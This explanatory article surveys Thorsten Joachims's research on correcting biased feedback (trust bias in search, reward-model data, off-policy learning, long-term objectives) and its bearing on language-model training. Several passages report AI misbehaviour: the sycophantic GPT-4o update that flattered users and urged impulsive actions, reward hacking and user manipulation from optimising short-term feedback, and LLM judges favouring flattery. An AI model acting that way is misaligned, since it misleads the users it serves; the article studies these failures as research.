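| Google team's correction | 80 | 100 |
| Affine correction | 40 | 100 |
| Users for whom the result was relevant | 40 | 100 |

IPS still ranks the worse result higher. The Google team multiplies each IPS weight by the chance that a result clicked at that position is relevant, εₖ⁺/(εₖ⁺ + εₖ⁻). This gets the order right in this example, but the formula assumes that half of all results are relevant, so it overrates A.

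Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke proved in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) that no choice of IPS weights can remove trust bias. Their affine correction subtracts the expected mistaken clicks before it rescales. With c equal to 1 for a click and 0 for none, each display counts as

(c − βₖ)/αₖ, where βₖ = pₖεₖ⁻ and αₖ = pₖ(εₖ⁺ − εₖ⁻)

Both α and β are 0.5 for A, so its total is (120 − 100)/0.5 = 40. A display without a click now counts against the result. The correction needs accurate error rates, and Vardasbi and his co-authors tested it only on simulated clicks.

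The Google team ran a live test in Gmail, with about 100 million queries for each method. Compared with IPS weights from swapping, their correction raised the share of searches that ended in a click by 0.33%. IPS weights from their own estimation algorithm, without trust bias, raised it by 0.26%, which was not statistically significant. The margins of error overlap heavily, so the test is weak evidence that modelling trust bias produced the gain.

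### Missing and mistaken judgments in reward models

These papers on trust bias are about search. Applying their distinction to the data used to train reward models is an inference, but the mathematics carries over fairly directly.

Most chatbot ratings are missing because few users press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Joachims and colleagues point out that IPS also works for star ratings from film viewers who choose what to rate. If programmers rate one answer in ten and other users one in a hundred, a developer could likewise give the other users' ratings ten times the weight. This works only if the propensity depends on things the developer can observe. If annoyed users rate more often than contented ones, the propensity depends on the user's opinion, which is missing when the user doesn't rate.

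Paid raters who compare two answers judge every pair they see, so little feedback on those pairs is missing, but their judgments may still be wrong. If 60% of raters pick the longer of two equally good answers, doubling the weight of every choice leaves the longer answer's share at 60%.

Developers can largely neutralise raters' preference for whichever answer comes first by randomising the order. Suppose one answer is better by one point under the Bradley-Terry formula, and coming first is worth another point. Raters will choose the better answer 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, for an average of 69%, compared with 73% without the bias. The reward model will slightly underestimate the difference between the answers but will still favour the better one. Randomising the order doesn't correct a preference for length or flattery, because these are the same in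 either position.

It is hard to establish how much raters err in these ways. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset widely used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers used lists, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Those answers may have been better in other ways, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest the same. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 such pairs.

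On these pairs, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features on average (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36). People chose the flattering version only about half the time, but language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. Across all features, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The reward models had apparently turned modest imbalances in the training data into general rules, so the raters were not the only source of error. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for the same fault with real votes, using pairs in which people preferred the answer that was shorter and no more heavily formatted.

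One remedy is to add training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiments, this reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Another is to estimate how much length adds to a reward model's score and subtract that amount, much as the affine correction subtracts mistaken clicks. But making an answer much longer changes what it says, whereas a search engine can move a result without changing it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that preference data alone may not be enough to tell whether a feature is irrelevant or part of what makes an answer good.

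They also found that correcting one bias can worsen another. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a length penalty, its answers became shorter as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. They proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, so developers have to train a model on the corrected reward and examine what it writes. None of the 30 corrections they reviewed was published with the evidence needed to show that it worked.

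### Why long texts are hard to reweight

Propensities also arise when a system's own choices determine which feedback exists. A log records how users reacted to the answer they got and nothing about the answers they might have got. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), by Swaminathan and Joachims, deals with training a new policy on such logs, which is called off-policy learning. The standard correction multiplies each recorded reward by

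π(y)/π₀(y)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the old policy gave the answer y, and π(y) is the probability that the new one would. Answers that the new policy favours more than the old one did count for more.

For a language model, the developer can calculate both probabilities exactly, without any swapping. But the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences per token compound. If the new model gives each token 1.1 times the old probability, the ratio for a 100-token answer is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and that one answer could outweigh thousands of others in the log.

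Ratios for different tokens will partly cancel out, but the estimate still gets noisier as answers get longer. Suppose each token's ratio is independently 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight, which governs how noisy the estimate is, grows by a factor of 1.01 per token. It is only about 2.7 after 100 tokens but about 21,000 after 1,000. By a standard rule of thumb, a log of 21,000 answers of that length gives roughly as much information as one unweighted answer. Clipping the weights would reduce the noise, but at such lengths it would also discard most of the correction.

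### Choosing prompts from logged clicks

Joachims's most direct work on this problem for language models is *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025), which he wrote as senior author with Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues. They train a small policy that chooses which prompt to give a fixed language model for each user. They argue that this is cheaper than retraining, works with models whose weights are secret, and does not risk undoing a model's safety training. It also uses feedback that users give anyway, whereas RLHF has to pay annotators, whose reliability is hard to check when tastes differ.

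With 1,000 possible prompts, the ratios can still be extreme. Different prompts often lead to similar sentences, so the researchers' method, Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO), replaces the ratio for the prompt with a ratio for the sentence and others close to it in meaning. It measures closeness using a language model's numerical representations of the sentences.

Suppose prompts A and B produce nearly identical film descriptions, unlike those from any other prompt. The old policy used A 1% of the time and B 24%, and the new policy would use A 50% of the time and B never. Weighting by prompt gives a click on one of A's descriptions a weight of 50 and ignores clicks on B's. DSO compares how often each policy produces that kind of description, 50% for the new policy and 25% for the old, and gives clicks from either prompt a weight of 2.

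The developer must decide how similar two sentences have to be to count as neighbours. A wide neighbourhood reduces noise but mixes sentences that users would react to differently. For example, it might well include both "suitable for children" and "unsuitable for children".

In simulations with 1,000 options, DSO learned a better policy from 500 records than the older methods did from 8,000. For a more realistic test, Kiyohara and colleagues had the language model Mistral-7B write film descriptions, using one of 1,000 keywords as the prompt. A second model, trained on data from the film-rating site MovieLens, simulated the users' reactions. With 50,000 logged reactions, DSO's gain over descriptions written without any keyword was on average about five times that of the other methods.

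DSO shows that off-policy learning can handle many options when their outputs overlap. It does not solve the problem of token-by-token ratios, because the policy it trains makes a single choice among 1,000 prompts. It also treats each reaction as the reward to maximise, so a description that gets clicks by misleading people would count as a success.

### Learning a reward model from copied answers

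Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, bring the idea of missing feedback to reward models themselves. Joachims was not involved. They want to train a reward model on actions such as copying an answer, and they name two obstacles:

- Implicit feedback contains no definite negatives, since a satisfied user may read an answer without copying it.
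- Some answers are more likely to prompt an action than others. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a line of friendly conversation, however much they liked it.

Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer if and only if they are satisfied with it and inclined to act. If R is the probability of satisfaction and T the probability of acting, then P(copy) = R·T, which has the same form as the examination model. Users fall into four groups, satisfied or not and active or not, and only satisfied, active users copy. For an answer that nobody copied, the chance that the user was satisfied anyway is

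R(1 − T)/(1 − R·T)

If an answer has R = 0.8 and the user doesn't copy it, the chance that the user was satisfied depends on T. It is 29% for a factual answer with T = 0.9 and 78% for a conversational answer with T = 0.1. ImplicitRM trains one predictor for R and another for T, uses them to calculate these chances, and then retrains both on the results. The predictor for R becomes the reward model.

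The researchers simulated implicit feedback by hiding labels in three datasets of explicit judgments. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPS | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best of the 14 other methods, including IPS | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
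| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

IPS did badly because Wang and colleagues had to combine it with the assumption that uncopied answers were bad. They needed it because a reward model that scores answers one at a time has to learn from bad answers as well as good ones. Joachims's ranking method doesn't need this assumption, since it only has to move clicked results up a list.

The better reward models also led to safer language models. After reinforcement learning with ImplicitRM's scores, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.926 on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests. It scored 0.838 when trained with the reward model that treated uncopied answers as bad, and 0.906 when trained with the best competitor tested.

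Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated chances of belonging to each group are correct, which is a strong assumption. An answer with R = 0.8 and T = 0.1 gets copied 8% of the time, and so does one with R = 0.1 and T = 0.8. Because R and T are interchangeable in the formulas, we cannot use copying data alone to distinguish a good answer that people seldom copy from a poor one that active users mostly reject. Search engines address the equivalent problem by moving the same result to different positions. For a chatbot, asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied would help to separate R from T, but it would require collecting some explicit feedback.

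ImplicitRM also treats every copied response as one the user approved of, and Wang and colleagues leave accidental and other noisy feedback to future work. If a user copies a confident but false answer, the method will count that answer as a success.

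## Feedback loops, long-term goals and his stated views on alignment

The corrections described so far work on a fixed log of past behaviour. But a system in daily use keeps adding to its log, and what it shows people determines what feedback it can learn from later. This feedback loop can give a lasting advantage to an item that got ahead early by chance.

### How early popularity feeds itself

*Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020), with Joachims as senior author, describes a news site that has to rank 20 articles each morning without knowing which are best. The site sorts them by how many times each has been read. The first visitor sees a random order and reads the third article. That article moves to the top, where more people see it, so it collects more reads. Even with unlimited visitors, the counts are not guaranteed to reflect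 the share of people who want to read each article.

Suppose every visitor looks at the top article and 63% look at the second, the drop-off Morik and colleagues use in their simulations. Half of visitors would like to read article A, and 60% would like to read article B. If A gets ahead early, 500 of the next 1,000 visitors will read A and only 378 will read B. A's lead keeps growing even though more visitors would like to read B.

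Inverse propensity scoring breaks this loop. Dividing B's reads by its propensity gives 378/0.63 = 600, which puts B ahead. Morik and colleagues proved that this estimate is right on average however the rankings depended on earlier clicks, provided every article always had some chance of being seen. They tested it on 30 real news articles with simulated readers. When they estimated each article's appeal from raw counts, the error stayed at around 0.25, while the error of the weighted estimate approached zero. In another simulation, the first visitors were all right-leaning, and their clicks had a lasting effect on the ranking by raw counts but not on the weighted one. The simulated readers followed the examination model exactly and the system knew the true propensities, so the method would probably do less well on a real site.

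A chatbot could get into a similar loop, although Morik and colleagues did not study chatbots. Say a model gives short answers 90% of the time and long ones 10% of the time, and users give a thumbs-up to a tenth of each. Over 1,000 conversations, the short answers collect 90 thumbs-ups and the long ones 10. A developer who compared the totals would wrongly conclude that users prefer short answers. Reinforcement learning normally avoids this mistake because it responds to the average reward per answer. But if long answers get unusually few thumbs-ups by chance and the model stops writing them altogether, their propensity is zero, and reweighting cannot recover reactions to answers that nobody saw.

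### When the count is right and the goal is wrong

Even with accurate estimates, a system's designers must still choose how to use them. In another of Morik and colleagues' examples, 51% of readers want only right-leaning articles and 49% want only left-leaning ones. Sorting ten articles of each kind by their true popularity puts all the right-leaning ones in the top ten places. The two-percentage-point gap in popularity becomes a far larger gap in exposure, which could drive left-leaning readers away.

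Their algorithm, FairCo, gives a bonus to articles from any group whose exposure has fallen behind its popularity, and the bonus grows with the shortfall. In the simulations, it greatly reduced the unfairness with only a small loss in ranking quality.

FairCo still assumes that a click shows what the reader wants. Suppose 30% of the people who see a misleading headline click on it. Inverse propensity scoring will recover that 30% correctly, and the site will keep promoting an article that its readers regret opening. Joachims warned about this kind of failure in *Designing AI Systems with Steerable Long-Term Dynamics*, an undated talk for a Microsoft Research seminar series, where he argued that naively training a system on people's choices may improve short-term engagement but not the long-term health of the platform.

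### A slow policy that chooses among fast ones

In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) developed a method for learning from long-term outcomes as well. They name chatbots alongside recommender systems as products that collect plenty of short-term feedback for training. They warn that optimising too hard for this feedback can lead to manipulation of users and to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

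On a video service, a click comes soon after a list of recommendations, and the developer knows which list prompted it. A subscription renewal comes once a month, after many lists, so it is hard to tell which ones influenced it. Reinforcement learning could in principle learn this, but renewals are too rare to train a large policy from scratch.

Rastogi and colleagues therefore split the learning into two stages. The developer first uses the plentiful fast feedback to train a small family of fast policies, which choose individual rankings or replies. There are two ways to create the family:

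- **Policy modification:** The developer trains one policy for short-term reward and then adjusts it in several ways, such as moving suspected clickbait down the list or making a language model's replies more varied.
- **Feedback modification:** The developer trains for different weightings of several signals, such as clicks, likes and purchases. In practice, one model can cover the whole family by taking the weighting as an input.

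A slow policy then uses the system's information about a user to select one of the fast policies for the next stretch of time. To train it, the developer applies the same off-policy correction to the slow rewards. That correction becomes very unstable for long texts, but here there are only a few fast policies to choose from. If the old system chose among six of them with equal probability, no weight can be larger than 6.

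### Where the 98% saving comes from

The case for the two stages rests on a result from learning theory called a PAC-Bayes bound. It limits the gap between how well a policy appears to do on n training samples and how well it really does:

gap ≤ O(√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n))

P is the learner's starting distribution over policies, Q is the target distribution, and KL measures how far apart they are. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The further Q is from P, the more samples the learner needs. Fast feedback can move P closer to Q.

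Rastogi and colleagues constructed an example with 50 parameters, in which fast feedback has already determined 49 and slow feedback has to adjust only one. The learner then needs about 98% fewer slow samples for the same guarantee, which they say could mean collecting data for weeks instead of years. The figure follows almost directly from the set-up, since 49 is 98% of 50. When the researchers also counted the fast samples, each as a tenth of a slow one because ten arrive in the same time, the reduction fell to 88.2%.

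The saving also depends on clicks being a fairly good guide to the long-term goal. If the best policy for clicks is further from the best long-term policy than an arbitrary starting point would be, training on clicks first makes the long-term policy harder to learn.

### Experiments with simulated users

In the conversational experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat to follow different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, using an existing reward model for each. A second copy of Llama played the user, either a child who wanted to avoid harmful content or an expert who wanted accurate and relevant answers. Each conversation began with a question from an Anthropic dataset and ran for five turns.

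The simulated user's ratings of single replies, from 0 to 1, served as the fast reward. At the end, the larger Llama-3-70b read the whole conversation and gave a slow reward of 1 if it judged that this user would be satisfied and 0 if not. The slow policy chose between a model that gave harmlessness 80% of the weight and one that gave helpfulness 80%.

The slow policy achieved higher satisfaction over whole conversations than either of the two fixed weightings or a random choice between them. Rastogi and colleagues show the scores only in a plot. They found that choosing the best reply at each turn could damage the conversation, because harmful replies that seemed acceptable individually added up to a bad result over five turns.

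The task was easy, however. The slow policy received the user's description in numerical form, and the judge received it in words. With two kinds of user and two weightings, the policy only had to learn which weighting suited which kind of user. A real chatbot would have to infer what users need from their behaviour, and five turns leave little time to discover harm.

In a second experiment, a language model suggested meals to simulated users, 1,500 in training and 300 in testing. The fast reward measured how well a suggestion matched the user's favourite cuisine. The slow reward, which represented a weekly return rate, also depended on variety, which some users valued much more than others did. The slow policy chose among six settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is.

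| How the temperature was set | Average slow reward |
|---|---|
| Always 0, the best setting for the fast reward | 0.48 |
| At random | 0.66 |
| Always 0.4, the best fixed setting for the slow reward | 0.77 |
| By the slow policy, for each user | 0.86 |

The scores varied by around 0.1 between runs, so the lead over the best fixed setting is less certain than the lead over temperature 0.

Rastogi and colleagues then added a third level to represent subscription renewal. Some of the simulated users did not want to use the service every week, and maximising their weekly returns made them less likely to renew. Even a weekly measure can therefore be too short-term. A third policy, which could limit how far the policy below it pursued weekly returns, did best on renewals.

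The last experiment used user features and viewing histories from KuaiRand, a dataset from a video platform, with 7,829 users for training and 1,174 for testing. The researchers simulated the clicks and return rates. Each group of users had a preferred type of video that affected whether they came back but not what they clicked. The slow policy learned to promote the right type to each group, which kept return rates high but lost some clicks.

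In all three experiments, the researchers decided what counted as a good long-term outcome without using any real person's satisfaction. They cite the lack of public data covering several timescales as a limitation. They had begun working with companies on real applications. They also caution that developers could use the same controls to give users more say over a system or to work against users.

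### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A real case of misleading short-term feedback came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts of the episode, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

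The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that they can favour agreeable answers. It suspects that the new signal, along with other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurement of how much the ratings contributed.

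OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong. In the trial, OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same feedback it had used to train the update, so the trial was unlikely to show that the ratings were a poor guide.

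OpenAI does not mention Joachims, and Rastogi and colleagues do not discuss the update, so any connection between them is an inference. At best, propensity weighting would have measured more accurately how much users like flattery.

The MultiScale method is more relevant, because a slow policy could set the weight of the thumbs signal according to a long-term outcome. OpenAI also responded to the incident by planning to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But a flattered user may well return more often and renew a subscription, so a slow policy that learned from either outcome could choose the sycophantic model again. The policy would have to learn from a measure of whether the advice helped people.

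Withdrawing one update did not end the wider problem of sycophancy. Anthropic's model Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to company figures that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026.

### Steering a model with a prompt

Users can also try to steer a model by telling it who they are. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2025), including Joachims, tested this with college application essays in *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models*. They define alignment partly by whom a model writes like, which is narrower than the usual concern with whether it acts as people intend.

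The researchers took essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective American university from the four admissions years up to 2022–23, nearly all written before ChatGPT's release. Removing very short essays left 29,232. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral then answered the same questions twice, once without any personal details and once given the applicant's sex, race, location and parents' education.

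A simple classifier told human essays from AI ones almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.998. It was less accurate at telling the two kinds of AI essay apart, scoring 0.816 or 0.869 depending on how the researchers represented the text. They also measured the similarity between pairs of essays, where a score of 1 means the essays' numerical representations point in the same direction.

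| Pair of essays | Average similarity across groups |
|---|---|
| Two human essays | 0.882–0.889 |
| Human essay and AI essay | 0.852–0.863 |
| AI essays with and without personal details | 0.952–0.957 |

The last row compares two essays by the same model for the same applicant, so some resemblance is expected. It still shows that adding personal details changed the essays little. For most racial groups, the details made the AI essays slightly less like those of real applicants. For Black applicants and those whose parents had no degree, they made the essays slightly more like real ones, but a gap remained.

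The models tended to repeat words from the essay question, such as "challenge" and "growth", while applicants wrote more about time and other people. When the models had personal details, they often inserted them mechanically. One GPT-4o essay opened by listing the applicant's home town, Asian heritage and college-educated parents.

Lee and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible, citing other researchers' findings that it makes stories more upbeat and outputs more alike. They did not test this, which would have required comparing models before and after RLHF. They also used a single short prompt and gave the models no samples of the applicant's writing, which would probably have been a better guide to style than race or sex. The models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

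Prompts can also change more than the user asked for. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues had language models rewrite texts to change attributes such as reading difficulty, and found that the models changed other attributes too. Reinforcement learning reduced these side effects but did not remove them. Joachims is not among the paper's four authors, but two of them, Tobias Schnabel and Adith Swaminathan, wrote the 2016 paper on propensity weighting with him.

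### What Joachims has said about alignment and policy

Joachims's public comments mostly concern control over systems already in use. In the 2020 *Interview with Dr. Thorsten Joachims*, he named privacy and fairness among the field's biggest challenges and asked how to audit AI systems effectively. He argued that existing laws assume people make their own decisions and need updating for systems that help automate those decisions. He said it was "very unclear" how society would regulate such systems. He saw promise in using methods from online recommendation in hiring, college admissions, lending and criminal justice, but worried about unintended consequences, since a bad job recommendation matters far more than a bad film recommendation. He recalled predicting in 2001 that click data would soon lead to public concern about privacy and then to regulation, and joked that he had been a few decades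 off.

In the undated Microsoft talk, he proposed letting platform operators control the platform's overall direction, beyond how users respond to individual recommendations. He gave a keynote titled *Towards Steerable AI Systems* at the 2024 conference of SIGIR, an association for research on search. According to the abstract in SIGIR's *Keynotes* (2024), Joachims argued that as AI systems increasingly act on people's behalf, people must be able to steer them towards actions that match their expectations and benefit them in the long run. He considered control by both users and platforms, and called for models that can reason about goals at several timescales. Rastogi and colleagues' method follows the same idea.

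The impact statement in the 2024 paper on learning from users' edits represents the views of all four authors. Tucker and colleagues point out that if ordinary use produces valuable training data, companies with many users gain an advantage. They want users to understand that developers may use their edits for personalisation, and note that language models can memorise and leak training data. They also warn that people could use personalisation to remove a model's safety features, and urge companies to guard against this.

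As Cornell's vice provost for AI strategy, Joachims helps lead the university's AI Initiative with Provost Kavita Bala. In May 2026, the university announced a three-year programme, which he and Bala oversee, to build AI literacy and develop tools for its own administration (*Cornell launches AI fellows initiative backed by $1.25 million donor gift*). Joachims has made no known public statements on alignment in this role, and he has no known position on catastrophic risk from AI, pausing its development or any particular law. His research on feedback gives no basis for inferring one.
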